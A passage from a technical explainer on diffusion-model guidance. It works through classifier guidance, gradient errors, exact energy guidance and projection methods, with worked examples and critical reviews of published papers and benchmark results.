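The same experiment shows the effect of the picker's errors. With a perfect picker, which keeps a correct image whenever the batch contains one, the base model needed between 7 and 8 images per prompt to match a single image from the fine-tuned model. With the vision-language model as picker, the base model was still behind at 32 images per prompt.

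## Classifier guidance and gradients that point the wrong way

Best-of-$n$ uses only the evaluator's scores, while gradient guidance uses the gradients of those scores, which describe how fast and in which direction the score changes as the sample changes. An evaluator can score samples accurately and still have badly wrong gradients. The simplest example is classifier guidance, the earliest form of gradient guidance. It uses a classifier to steer a diffusion model towards a class, such as "goldfinch".

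### The guidance term from Bayes' rule

To sample images of class $y$, the sampler needs the score function of the noisy images in that class, $\nabla \log p_t(x \mid y)$. Bayes' rule gives

$$p_t(x \mid y) = \frac{p_t(x)\,p_t(y \mid x)}{p(y)}.$$

Taking logarithms and then the gradient in $x$ removes $p(y)$, which does not depend on $x$:

$$\nabla \log p_t(x \mid y) = \nabla \log p_t(x) + \nabla \log p_t(y \mid x).$$

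The base model supplies the first term. The second is the guidance term, in which $p_t(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the clean image behind the noisy $x$ belongs to class $y$. Developers estimate this probability with a classifier that is trained on labelled images with added noise and takes the noise level as a second input.

Users can multiply the guidance term by a strength $\lambda$. At each noise level, the sampler then targets a tilted density proportional to $p_t(x)\,p_t(y \mid x)^\lambda$. Compared with the base model, this raises the density of an image with class probability 0.9 relative to one with probability 0.6 by a factor of $1.5^\lambda$, or about 58 at $\lambda = 10$, so high strengths reduce variety. As with classifier-free guidance, the finished samples do not exactly follow the tilted distribution at strengths above 1.

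An overconfident classifier guides sampling too weakly. With two classes, write the class probability as $p = 1/(1 + e^{-u})$, where $u$ is the classifier's raw output. The guidance term is then $(1 - p)\nabla u$, which is half of $\nabla u$ at $p = 0.5$ but only a thousandth of it at $p = 0.999$. A classifier that becomes certain while the image is still mostly noise therefore has almost no further influence. *Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization* (2025) reports this early certainty in practice, with the most confident quarter of samples having near-perfect class confidence through most of the sampling process.

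### Accurate values, inaccurate slopes

Wrong gradients can do more harm than weak ones because they push the sample in the wrong direction. Classifier training does little to prevent them, because its usual loss, cross-entropy, depends only on the predicted probabilities and not on how they change between neighbouring inputs.

Suppose the error in the predicted probability is $\frac{1}{n}\sin(nx)$ along some direction $x$. With $n = 1{,}000$, the prediction is never off by more than 0.001, which no ordinary test would detect. But the slope of the error is $\cos(1{,}000x)$, which varies between −1 and 1. If the true probability is $0.5 + 0.3\tanh(x)$, its slope is steepest at $x = 0$, where it reaches 0.3. Near there, the slope of the predicted probability has the wrong sign at about 40% of points. Near $x = 2$, where the true slope is only about 0.02, it has the wrong sign at almost half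 of them.

Sahu and colleagues tested the ripple construction from the first section on this same true probability, in a 50-dimensional space where only the first coordinate matters. They multiplied the probability by $1 + \delta\sin(nx_1)$ wherever it was below 0.7. With $\delta = 1/n$, raising $n$ from 10 to 1,000 reduced the KL divergence between the true and predicted class probabilities from about $2 \times 10^{-3}$ to $2 \times 10^{-7}$, but the mean squared error of the guidance term stayed at about 0.34. Using no guidance would give an error of about 0.18, the mean square of the correct guidance term, so by this measure the nearly perfect classifier was worse than no classifier.

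With taller ripples ($\delta = 1/\sqrt{n}$), the guidance error rose from about 4 to about 300 while the KL divergence still fell. The divergence grows with $\delta^2$ and the guidance error with $(n\delta)^2$. The construction works for nearly any data distribution, as long as the class is uncertain for some inputs and its probability varies smoothly.

These figures measure the error of the guidance vector, not the quality of finished samples. Errors from ripples this closely spaced would partly cancel over a sampling run, because the fresh noise at each step moves the sample across many ripples. Slope errors that keep the same direction over longer distances do not cancel this way.

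### How smoothness limits the error

The ripple example needs extreme curvature, and a limit on curvature rules it out. Suppose that the error in a function's value is never larger than $e$ and that the slope of the error changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance. If the slope error is $g$ at some point, it takes a distance of at least $g/K$ on each side to fall to zero. Over that stretch the value error changes by at least $g^2/K$. It can't change by more than $2e$, from $-e$ to $e$, so

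$$g^2 \leq 2eK.$$

For the ripple, $e = 1/n$ and $K = n$, so the bound is 2 for every $n$ and doesn't guarantee that the slope error shrinks as the values become more accurate. If $K$ is fixed, more accurate values do lower the bound on the slope error, although slowly.

Sahu and colleagues prove a version of this for diffusion models. They assume bounded data and a twice-differentiable classifier whose log probabilities obey the same limits on slope and curvature as the true ones. The true probabilities obey them automatically, because adding noise to the data smooths them. If the KL divergence between true and predicted class probabilities at noise level $t$ is at most $\varepsilon^2$, then

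$$\text{mean squared guidance error} \;\leq\; \frac{C\,\varepsilon}{\sigma_t^2\,P(y)}\,(d + \text{logarithmic terms}),$$

where $C$ is a constant, $d$ is the number of dimensions and $P(y)$ is the share of the data in class $y$. With the noise level and class held fixed, and logarithms ignored, this is the bound they write as $\widetilde{O}(d\varepsilon)$. Since $\varepsilon$ is the square root of the divergence, a classifier with a divergence 100 times smaller has a guaranteed guidance error only 10 times smaller. No better rate in $\varepsilon$ is possible under these assumptions. Sahu and colleagues construct smooth classifiers whose divergence is of order $\varepsilon^2$ and whose guidance error really is of order $\varepsilon$.

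The guarantee weakens for rare classes and for nearly clean samples, where $\sigma_t$ is small. It also weakens very quickly as the guidance strength $\lambda$ increases. The paper's bound on the difference between the actual output and that of an ideally guided sampler multiplies the guidance error by $\lambda^2/P(y)^\lambda$. For a class that makes up one image in 1,000, this factor is 1,000 at $\lambda = 1$ and $2.5 \times 10^{16}$ at $\lambda = 5$. A bound that large is too loose to be useful, but it doesn't imply that real errors grow at the same rate.

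Sahu and colleagues also concede that typical deep networks may not meet some of the smoothness conditions. They advise choosing guidance classifiers for smoothness as well as accuracy. When they compared ripples of different heights at matched KL divergence, the guidance errors differed substantially and were smallest for the smoothest ripples.

### Classifiers trained only on clean images

A classifier for noisy images has to match the noise of a particular diffusion model, and developers must train a new one for each new condition. Ready-made networks for clean images are plentiful, so many developers would rather use those. Researchers call this approach training-free guidance because neither the diffusion model nor the ready-made network needs further training.

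Classifiers trained only on clean images fail early as noise is added. Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, trained two copies of a small network to predict whether a face photograph carries the label "female", one on clean photographs and one on noisy ones. They then added noise in 400 steps. The clean-trained copy was guessing at random before a quarter of the steps were done. Generation runs from noise to a clean image, so this copy would be guessing for more than the first three quarters of the process. Its gradients also changed abruptly from one noise level to the next. When they used these gradients to guide a diffusion model, the updates were so large that the process broke down and produced no samples.

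A raw gradient can damage noisy samples even when the objective is known exactly. Suppose all clean samples lie on the horizontal axis of a plane, at $(u, 0)$ with $u$ standard normal, and the objective is $x_1 + x_2$. Its gradient is $(1, 1)$ everywhere. The second component is useless because every clean sample has $x_2 = 0$, but it still pushes the sample upwards at every step. The base model's score function pulls the sample back towards the axis, but the network learned that pull from noised clean samples, so the pull may be wrong for samples that guidance has pushed away.

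Guo, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Guidance for Diffusion Models*, study this with data confined to a $d$-dimensional subspace of a much larger space. The subspace represents the regularities of real data, such as symmetries and repeated patterns. For one noise schedule, they prove that a gradient perpendicular to the subspace leaves the average sample outside it, by an amount that grows with the guidance strength. But with an exact score function and the constant-rate schedule of the first section, the pull towards the axis grows without limit as the noise vanishes, and would eventually return the samples in the example to the axis. How much damage lasts in practice therefore depends on the schedule, the step size and the errors of the score network.

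Their alternative is to take the gradient through the denoiser. They first compute the predicted clean sample, $\hat{x}_0 = \mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid x_t]$, and then add

$$-\beta_t\,\nabla_{x_t}\left(s - g^\top \hat{x}_0\right)^2,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the objective, $s$ is a target score and $\beta_t$ sets the strength. In the example, $\hat{x}_0 = (a_t x_1, 0)$, so the new term points along $(1, 0)$ and has no vertical component.

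The same filtering happens in general. By the chain rule, differentiating through the denoiser multiplies $g$ by the matrix

$$\frac{\partial \hat{x}_0}{\partial x_t} = \frac{a_t}{\sigma_t^2}\,\mathrm{Cov}[x_0 \mid x_t],$$

which describes how the clean samples compatible with $x_t$ vary. If they don't vary in some direction, the matrix removes that direction from the guidance. Guo and colleagues prove that with an exact denoiser the added vector lies in the subspace for any data distribution confined to it. This is a weaker property than being the exact term for the tilted distribution, which the predicted clean sample in general only approximates. The method also needs much more memory, since the gradient has to pass through the diffusion model at every step.

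In a simulation with data on a 16-dimensional subspace of a 64-dimensional space, Guo and colleagues found that the filtered gradient kept samples much closer to the subspace than the raw gradient did. When they also fine-tuned the base model on its own guided outputs, samples drifted further from the subspace with both gradients, especially the raw one.

Guidance can preserve the structure of the data while optimising a meaningless objective. In a test with the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, the evaluator was an image network with random weights in its final layer, so its score was meaningless. Guidance with the filtered gradient raised the score, and over repeated rounds the pictures changed from realistic photographs to abstract, stylised images. The base model slowed this change. For a concave objective and a linear score function, Guo and colleagues prove that repeated guidance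 settles near a compromise between the objective and a penalty for leaving the training data, which is largest in directions where the data vary least.

### Adversarial gradients

Filtering through the denoiser also does not fix an older weakness of image classifiers. Tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image can completely change a classifier's output, even though a person cannot see them. Researchers find these "adversarial" changes by following the classifier's gradient, which guidance also does.

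In *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) guided a diffusion model towards the class "indigo bird" with ResNet-50, a standard classifier trained on clean images, and took its gradient through the predicted clean image. The classifier's loss fluctuated at high noise, then dropped quickly, ending about as low as for real photographs of indigo buntings from the training set. This happened both in a run that produced the bird and in a failed run whose picture contained no indigo bird.

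The classifier is generally accurate on photographs of birds. The failed image is a special case, reached by following the classifier's gradient, so accuracy on real photographs is a poor guide to the classifier's reliability on guided samples.

Shen and colleagues attribute the failure to steepness. The steeper a classifier's output is, the more a small and meaningless change can alter it. They prove that averaging a loss over random noise makes it gentler. If the loss is bounded by $C$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the slope of the averaged loss is at most

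$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{C}{\sigma}.$$

Averaging the earlier ripple, $\frac{1}{n}\sin(nx)$, over Gaussian noise multiplies it by $e^{-n^2\sigma^2/2}$. With $n = 1{,}000$ and $\sigma = 0.01$, the factor is $e^{-50}$, so the ripple practically disappears.

This helps to explain why classifiers trained on noisy images guide better, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. The theorem applies to the exact average, which a trained network only approximates. The network can closely match the smooth average's values but not its slopes, which is the gap that Sahu and colleagues identified.

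To compare the gradients directly, Shen and colleagues started from random backgrounds and took 1,000 gradient steps towards "cock" or "goldfinch", without any diffusion model. The noise-trained classifier produced recognisable traces of the birds, but the ordinary ResNet-50 did not. As a reference, they included an adversarially robust classifier, trained to resist deliberately misleading changes to its inputs. Noise training and adversarial training both help guidance by making it harder to change the classifier's output without changing what the image shows. However, the comparison was mainly visual, and recognisable gradients don't by themselves prove that guided samples follow the intended distribution.

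### Repairs that keep the classifier

Retraining the classifier defeats the purpose of training-free guidance, so Shen and colleagues instead smooth the classifier's gradient during sampling. They average it over 10 copies of the predicted clean image, which they randomly shift, resize, recolour or partly cover. Averaging over noisy copies would be more direct, but images have so many dimensions that it would take an impractical number of copies. The random transformations leave a real goldfinch recognisable but often disrupt a pattern that fools the classifier only in one exact arrangement of pixels. With this averaging, ResNet-50's gradients began to show the colour and shape of the target object.

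Their second repair takes larger guidance steps when the classifier's gradient is small compared with the noise that the diffusion model predicts. In one test, they tried to get left-facing faces from a model that mostly produced right-facing ones. Fifty sampling steps were enough with the adaptive step sizes but not with ordinary ones. The adaptive sizes help guidance reach its goal faster, but they would also do so if the goal were wrong.

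Vaeth and colleagues instead average the gradients over time. Applying their clean-trained classifier to the predicted clean image restored most of its accuracy, but its gradients still changed more between neighbouring noise levels than those of the noise-trained copy. They therefore replaced each gradient with a running average that gives the newest gradient a weight of 1% and the previous average 99%. Gradients that keep changing direction mostly cancel, while consistent ones accumulate. Because the average starts at zero, it also keeps guidance weak in the earliest steps, when the image is almost pure noise and the gradients are least reliable.

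The combination worked better than the noise-trained classifier on the face data. Vaeth and colleagues measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance, which compares statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they are more alike. The combination's best distance from real images of the target class was 13.9, lower than the noise-trained classifier achieved at any strength they tried. On a simpler set of sports-ball drawings, the share of images classified as baseballs rose from 30% to 91%, and the distance from real baseball images fell from 155 to 18.5.

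The 91% comes from the guiding classifier itself, so the distance from real images of the class is a more independent check. On the face data, accuracy on the target class stayed high once guidance was strong enough. But for every version that produced images, including the one with the noise-trained classifier, the distance fell only up to a certain guidance strength and then rose again.

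## Energy guidance and the steering of half-denoised samples

In classifier guidance, a classifier trained on noisy images learns the average of $p(y \mid x_0)$ over the clean images that $x_t$ could have come from, which is exactly what the sampler needs at $\lambda = 1$. Most other evaluators output a number that isn't a probability, such as a predicted binding strength. Steering by such a number is called energy guidance, where the energy is the negative of the evaluator's score. The evaluator rates finished samples, but the sampler has to steer unfinished ones, and the usual ways of applying the score to unfinished samples cause the guidance error described in the first section.

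### The exact guidance term

To end at the tilted distribution, the sampler needs the score function of tilted samples with noise added. Their density at noise level $t$ is

$$p_{\lambda,t}(x_t) = \int p(x_t \mid x_0)\,\frac{p(x_0)\,e^{\lambda r(x_0)}}{Z_\lambda}\,dx_0 = \frac{p_t(x_t)\,\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda r(x_0)} \mid x_t]}{Z_\lambda}.$$

The second step uses Bayes' rule to replace $p(x_t \mid x_0)\,p(x_0)$ with $p_t(x_t)\,p(x_0 \mid x_t)$. Taking the logarithm and then the gradient in $x_t$ removes $Z_\lambda$:

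$$\nabla \log p_{\lambda,t}(x_t) = \nabla \log p_t(x_t) + \nabla \log \mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda r(x_0)} \mid x_t].$$

The last term is the exact guidance term. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023) derived it in this form in *Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling in Offline Reinforcement Learning* and pointed out that earlier energy-guided samplers all used a different term. We write $h_t(x_t)$ for the logarithm in the exact term. For a clean sample, $h_0$ is $\lambda r(x_0)$. Near pure noise, $x_t$ carries almost no information about $x_0$, so $h_t$ is nearly constant and the guidance term is close to zero.

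The denoising identity from the first section gives the same term in another form:

$$\nabla h_t(x_t) = \frac{a_t}{\sigma_t^2}\left(\mathbb{E}_\lambda[x_0 \mid x_t] - \mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid x_t]\right).$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the clean samples $x_0$ that could have produced $x_t$, and $\mathbb{E}_\lambda$ is the same average with each sample's weight multiplied by $e^{\lambda r(x_0)}$. The base model provides the plain average but not the weighted one, which depends on the full distribution of possible clean samples, not just their mean.

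So the guidance term is unknown even when $r$ is known exactly. Running the sampler to the end many times from each half-denoised sample would give an estimate, but that takes a lot of compute, and a small batch can easily miss the rare samples with high scores. At $\lambda = 1$, a clean sample that scores 10 counts about 22,000 times as much as one that scores 0, so a sample that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing can contribute most of the average.

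### Regression and the predicted clean sample

Two substitutes that take less computation are common. The first trains a network on noisy samples to predict the score of the clean sample behind them by minimising squared error. With enough data and capacity, the network learns $\mathbb{E}[r(x_0) \mid x_t]$, and the sampler uses $\lambda$ times the network's gradient. The second needs no training. It scores the predicted clean sample $\hat{x}_0 = \mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid x_t]$ and takes the gradient through the denoiser, as the training-free methods of the previous section do.

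| Method | Quantity whose gradient steers the sample |
| --- | --- |
| Exact | $\log \mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda r(x_0)} \mid x_t]$ |
| Regression | $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[r(x_0) \mid x_t]$ |
| Predicted clean sample | $\lambda\,r(\mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid x_t])$ |

The three differ only in when they take the average. Jensen's inequality says that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. Since the exponential is convex,

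$$\log \mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda r(x_0)} \mid x_t] \;\geq\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[r(x_0) \mid x_t],$$

with equality only if all the clean samples that could lie behind $x_t$ have the same score. (Lu and colleagues print this inequality the wrong way round, but their method doesn't depend on it.)

An underestimate does no harm by itself, because a constant difference has no gradient. In the Gaussian example of the first section, the exact quantity exceeds the regression value by $\lambda^2\sigma_t^2/2$ at every $x_t$, so regression gives the correct guidance term, $\lambda a_t$. The predicted clean sample gives it too. For small $\lambda$, the general relation is

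$$h_t(x_t) \approx \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[r(x_0) \mid x_t] + \frac{\lambda^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}[r(x_0) \mid x_t].$$

Regression predicts a half-denoised sample's expected score but ignores the variance in that score. It therefore treats two samples with the same expected score as equal, even though the one with the less certain outcome is worth more because later steps can still steer it towards its better outcomes. This error shrinks near the end of sampling, when little uncertainty remains.

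The predicted clean sample $\hat{x}_0$ is an average, and scoring it gives too low a value if the evaluator is convex and too high a value if it is concave. Most evaluators are neither, so Jensen's inequality doesn't determine the sign of the error. The average also may not resemble any real sample. If $x_t$ could become either of two very different faces, $\hat{x}_0$ is a blurred blend of both.

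### A score of 10 or nothing

Suppose that every finished sample scores either 10 or 0, that $\lambda = 1$, and that a half-denoised sample ends with a score of 10 with probability $q$. The exact quantity is $\log(1 - q + q e^{10})$, and regression learns $10q$. Both guidance terms are multiples of $\nabla q$, so the slopes in $q$ determine how strongly each method steers. The slope is always 10 for regression, while the exact slope is close to $1/q$ unless $q$ is tiny.

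Suppose the only clean samples are $x_0 = -1$, which scores 0, and $x_0 = 1$, which scores 10. The evaluator $r(x) = 10/(1 + e^{-10x})$ is accurate to within 0.001 on both. If $q$ is the probability that $x_0 = 1$ given the half-denoised sample, the predicted clean sample is $2q - 1$. This lies between the two clean samples, where the evaluator's values don't correspond to any real sample.

| Probability $q$ of scoring 10 | Exact slope | Regression slope | Slope from the predicted clean sample |
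| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 100 | 10 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 10 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 10 | 0.07 |

If 1% of the base model's samples score 10, $q$ starts near 0.01, where regression steers ten times too weakly. Above $q = 0.1$ it steers too strongly, by a factor of five at $q = 0.5$. Guidance computed from the predicted clean sample is almost zero until $q$ is close to 0.5, and then it is far too strong.

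These errors have a large effect on the finished samples. Take the sampler that adds fresh noise, with an exact score function and tiny steps. Without guidance, $q$ moves up and down at random, with no overall drift, until it reaches 0 or 1. Guidance adds a drift proportional to the slopes in the table. If $h(q)$ stands for whichever of the three quantities the sampler uses, a sample that starts at $q_0$ ends with a score of 10 with probability

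$$\frac{\int_0^{q_0} e^{-2h(q)}\,dq}{\int_0^1 e^{-2h(q)}\,dq}.$$

When sampling starts from $q_0 = 0.01$, exact guidance produces the high score in 99.6% of samples, the same share as in the tilted distribution. Guidance that uses regression produces it in 18% of samples, and guidance that uses the predicted clean sample produces it in 3%.

A user who sees only 18% would probably increase the guidance strength. Regression reaches 99.6% if its guidance term is 27 times larger, but the push at $q = 0.5$ is then 135 times too strong. This does no harm when only two scores are possible. With a wide range of scores, such late pushes could move samples much further than the tilted distribution requires, towards the highest scores, where evaluator errors are most common.

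The calculation is also the same whether or not the 10s are correct. If the evaluator mistakenly gives 10 to 1% of samples, exact guidance fills almost the entire output with such samples, whereas regression mostly does not.

### Contrastive energy prediction

Lu and colleagues trained a network $f(x_t, t)$ to learn $h_t$ itself. Each training step draws $K$ clean samples from the data and adds noise of the same level to all of them. The network assigns a number to each noisy sample, and a softmax turns these numbers into shares that sum to one. The loss is

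$$-\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{\lambda r(x_0^{(i)})}\,\log \frac{e^{f(x_t^{(i)},\,t)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f(x_t^{(j)},\,t)}}.$$

The network lowers this loss by giving larger shares to the noisy versions of high-scoring samples. It receives only the noisy versions, and each could have come from different clean samples, so over many draws the weight on a given $x_t$ averages to $\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda r(x_0)} \mid x_t]$, which is $e^{h_t(x_t)}$. For fixed weights, this kind of loss is smallest when the network's shares are proportional to the weights. If this holds for every possible group of noisy samples, $f$ can differ from $h_t$ only by a constant at each noise level, and taking the gradient removes the constant.

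The method avoids the error of regressing on the raw scores because it exponentiates the scores before averaging them. Regressing $e^{\lambda r(x_0)}$ on the noisy samples also averages the exponentiated scores, and in theory it has the same exact solution. But a few very large values then account for most of the squared error, and Lu and colleagues found the training unstable.

Their theorem assumes unlimited data and unlimited network capacity, so it applies only to the perfect solution. A network whose outputs are close to that solution's can still have inaccurate gradients, as Sahu and colleagues found for classifiers.

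Lu and colleagues also used a different loss in practice from the one in the theorem. To keep training stable, they divided the weights in each group by their sum, so that every group counts equally. They acknowledge that this introduces a bias, which shrinks as $K$ grows. In the example above, the bias is in the same direction as regression's error. With $q = 0.01$ and groups of 16, about 85% of groups contain no high scorer. The original loss gives such a group almost no weight, but the normalised loss counts it in full and pulls the network towards equal shares. At high noise, where every sample in the group has $q$ near 0.01, a network trained with the normalised loss should learn a slope of about 15 for groups of 16 and 28 for groups of 32. Regression gives 10, and the correct value is 100.

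In two-dimensional tests with a known evaluator, the contrastive network produced samples closest to the target, followed by regression and then by the method using the predicted clean sample. The differences were largest at high $\lambda$. For images of a requested class, the contrastive loss did about as well as ordinary classifier guidance. At a resolution of 256 × 256, its Fréchet inception distance was 4.74, compared with 4.59 for the classifier. Similar results are expected in theory, since both losses lead to the same term at $\lambda = 1$.

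### What the exact term was worth in offline reinforcement learning

The main tests came from offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act from a fixed set of recordings, without trying anything out during training. The base model was a diffusion model of the actions in the recordings, given the current state of a simulated robot. The evaluator was a Q function, a network trained to predict the total future reward after an action. The contrastive loss needs several actions for the same state, but the recordings contain only one for each, so Lu and colleagues drew 16 or 32 actions per state from the base model.

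The experiments used two groups of tasks from D4RL, a standard benchmark. In the locomotion tasks, a simulated robot has to run forwards as fast as possible. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to walk through a maze to a goal. The table gives average scores for different ways of using the evaluator.

| Use of the evaluator | Locomotion | AntMaze |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contrastive guidance | 86.6 | 78.3 |
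| Best of 50 actions | 76.9 | 63.0 |
| Guidance from regression on the score | 68.0 | 46.4 |
| Guidance from regression on the exponentiated score | 58.1 | 24.5 |

The three guided versions differed only in the loss used to train the guidance network, so the 32-point gap on AntMaze comes from guidance error, not from the evaluator or the base model. This bears on the dispute in the first section about which errors do the most damage. Both figures for the best of 50 actions match those the paper gives for a different algorithm, implicit Q-learning, so they may be a copying mistake.

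The comparison may still exaggerate the contrastive network's advantage. Lu and colleagues multiplied the learned guidance term by an extra factor, which they chose for each task by trying values of up to 10 in the simulator. They kept the other settings unchanged when they switched to regression. Regression needs a different factor, as the worked example shows, so settings that suited the contrastive network may have put regression at a disadvantage. Choosing the factor in the simulator also means choosing it by the true objective, which is impossible with only recordings.

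As with classifier guidance, samples drawn with a factor other than 1 do not follow the tilted distribution. Changing the factor also has a different effect from changing $\lambda$. In the example, raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 2 leaves the exact slope at $q = 0.01$ near 100, whereas doubling the factor doubles the slope. Lu and colleagues settled on factors from 1 to 10, with the largest in locomotion tasks whose recordings came from a mediocre controller. They suspect their network was too small to learn the exact term. The bias from normalising the weights would also make the guidance too weak.

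Compared with other published methods, the contrastive version had a clear lead only on AntMaze, where the best competitor averaged 74.2 by resampling from 32 candidate actions according to their Q values. On locomotion, Diffusion-QL averaged 86.3, almost the same as the contrastive version, but it generated 50 candidate actions and executed the one with the highest Q value. With a single candidate, it averaged 75.6.

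### Learning the tilted model directly

Later work has used the same theorem with other training methods. *Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studies robots that learn first from recordings and then from a limited amount of live practice. Its energies make generated training data resemble what the robot would encounter under its current behaviour, rather than representing an evaluator's score. One energy covers the states the robot visits, another its actions, and a third the states that follow. The networks learn these energies by distinguishing real samples from generated ones at each noise level. Adding the generated data to two existing learning methods improved their results by 20% on average.

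In *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models*, Jiao, Chen and Li (2025) train a second denoiser instead of learning $h_t$. They train it in the usual way, except that they multiply its squared error on each training sample by $e^{\lambda r(x_0)}$, so it learns the score function of the tilted distribution. Subtracting the base model's score function leaves the exact guidance term, which the sampler multiplies by a factor $w$. Changing $\lambda$ requires retraining the second denoiser, but changing $w$ does not.

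They also prove a guarantee that holds for any positive $w$. For the constant-rate schedule of the first section, it reads

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{guided}}[e^{\lambda r(x_0)}] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{unguided}}[e^{\lambda r(x_0)}] = w \int_0^T \mathbb{E}_{\text{guided}}\!\left[e^{h_t(x_t)}\,\lVert \nabla h_t(x_t) \rVert^2\right] dt,$$

where both samplers start from the same noise. Nothing inside the integral can be negative, so guidance always raises the average of $e^{\lambda r(x_0)}$ unless the guidance term is zero everywhere. The proof assumes continuous time and exact score functions, and a further theorem in the paper bounds the effect of finite steps and imperfect scores.

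The guarantee covers the average of the exponentiated score, which can rise while the average score falls. If every sample scores 5, the average of $e^{r}$ is 148. If 1% score 10 and the rest score 0, it is 221, although the average score has dropped to 0.1. For evaluators whose scores are always positive, Jiao and colleagues show that weighting by the score itself gives the same kind of guarantee for the average score.

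The true objective appears in neither version. In the Gaussian example of the first section, a factor of $w$ moves the samples to $N(w\lambda, 1)$. The theorem holds both at $w\lambda = 2$ and at $w\lambda = 12$, but at 12 the samples are worse than unguided ones. Jiao and colleagues describe the aim as improving the reward rather than maximising it, and they warn that moving too far from the base model can lead to over-optimisation. Their small simulation used two normal distributions centred on −1 and 1 and a reward that peaked at 2. When $w$ was 1 or more, the samples gathered around 2 and no longer resembled the original distribution.

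The same theory shows that classifier-free guidance lowers the average of $1/p(y \mid x_0)$, which depends mostly on the least recognisable samples. The result doesn't apply to each image individually, and in a test with 20,000 ImageNet samples, every guidance strength made some images less recognisable.

### The guidance gap and projection onto recorded data

Many robot planners still use regression. These planners generate a whole trajectory of states and actions at once, and a regression network trained on noisy trajectories steers them towards high predicted returns. Lee and Choi (2025), in *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning*, define the guidance gap as the length of the difference between the exact guidance term and the regression term. They state that if the return isn't constant, there is a noisy sample $x_t$ at which

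$$\text{guidance gap} \;\geq\; \frac{c\sqrt{d}}{\sigma_t},$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $c$ is a positive constant that doesn't depend on it. Since long trajectories have many dimensions, Lee and Choi conclude that guidance becomes less reliable as plans grow longer.

The bound is weaker than that conclusion suggests. It applies to at least one noisy sample, but the sampler may almost never visit that sample. It also can't hold for every non-constant return, because with a standard normal base model and a linear evaluator the gap is zero at every noisy sample in any number of dimensions. The proof uses Jensen's inequality to derive a positive mean for a weighting factor, but that mean is $1 - \mathbb{E}[r(x_0) \mid x_t]$, which is negative whenever the expected score exceeds 1.

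The gap does grow with $\sqrt{d}$ in some cases. Suppose a noisy trajectory could become either of two clean ones that differ by the same amount in all $d$ coordinates, and one scores 10 and the other 0. The length of $\nabla q$ then grows with $\sqrt{d}$, and so does the gap. But the base model's score function typically has a length of about $\sqrt{d}/\sigma_t$, so the gap need not grow relative to it.

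Lee and Choi's remedy, LoMAP, leaves the regression network as it is and corrects the sample after each guided step:

1. Predict the clean trajectory from the current noisy one.
2. Find the recorded trajectories most similar to this prediction.
3. Add noise to them at the current level.
4. Find the few directions that account for 99% of the variation among these noisy neighbours.
5. Project the current sample onto those directions.

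The projection requires no training. It removes movement in directions along which similar recorded trajectories don't vary, but it can't correct a push that has the right direction and the wrong strength, like the one in the worked example.

On AntMaze, LoMAP raised the average score of Diffuser, an early trajectory planner, from 13.3 to 34.2. It raised the average for Hierarchical Diffuser, in which one model proposes intermediate goals and another fills in the movements between them, from 55.3 to 86.7. Lee and Choi applied the projection only to the model that proposes the goals. In the larger mazes, Hierarchical Diffuser's scores rose from 54.7 to 74.0 and from 46.0 to 82.0. Without the projection, plans often ran through walls. On the locomotion tasks, Diffuser's score rose less, from 77.5 to 82.8, and the generated movements also matched the simulator's physics more closely.

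These gains don't measure the guidance gap, because the projection also removes other errors. In a simpler maze test, Lee and Choi gave the planner only a start and a goal, and counted the pair as failed if any of its plans crossed a wall. With 30 plans per pair, LoMAP reduced the failure rate from 66% to 38%. This test had no return to maximise, so many of the invalid plans probably came from the base model and not from guidance.

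Lee and Choi acknowledge that staying close to the recordings makes the planner less likely to find routes that nobody recorded. Their similarity measure may also work poorly for very high-dimensional data such as camera images.

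## Guidance estimated from a few samples

One way to estimate the exact guidance term is to draw a few of the clean samples that $x_t$ could become and average $e^{\lambda r(x_0)}$ over them. With $k$ samples $x_0^{(1)}, \dots, x_0^{(k)}$, the sampler replaces $h_t(x_t)$ with

$$\hat{h}_t(x_t) = \log \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{\lambda r(x_0^{(i)})}$$

and takes the gradient through the network that turned $x_t$ into the samples. The estimate converges to the exact term as $k$ grows. But developers usually keep $k$ small to save compute, and for small $k$ the estimate is biased. This bias is the guidance error that Dandapanthula and Boffi blame for the symptoms mentioned in the first section. It can carry samples much too far towards the evaluator's peak.

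### Overshooting a known peak

Let the base model be a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$, and let $r(x) = -(x-a)^2$ be both the evaluator and the true objective, with its peak at $a$. Write $\kappa = \lambda s^2$. The tilted distribution is again normal, with

$$\text{mean } \mu + \frac{2\kappa}{1+2\kappa}\,(a-\mu), \qquad \text{variance } \frac{s^2}{1+2\kappa}.$$

Guidance with $k = 1$ also produces a normal distribution, but with

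$$\text{mean } \mu + 2\sqrt{\kappa}\,e^{-\kappa}\!\int_0^{\sqrt{\kappa}}\! e^{u^2}du\;(a-\mu), \qquad \text{variance } s^2 e^{-2\kappa}.$$

| κ | Distance moved to the peak, exact | Distance moved, one sample | Variance left, exact | Variance left, one sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.08 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
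| 3 | 0.86 | 1.26 | 0.14 | 0.002 |

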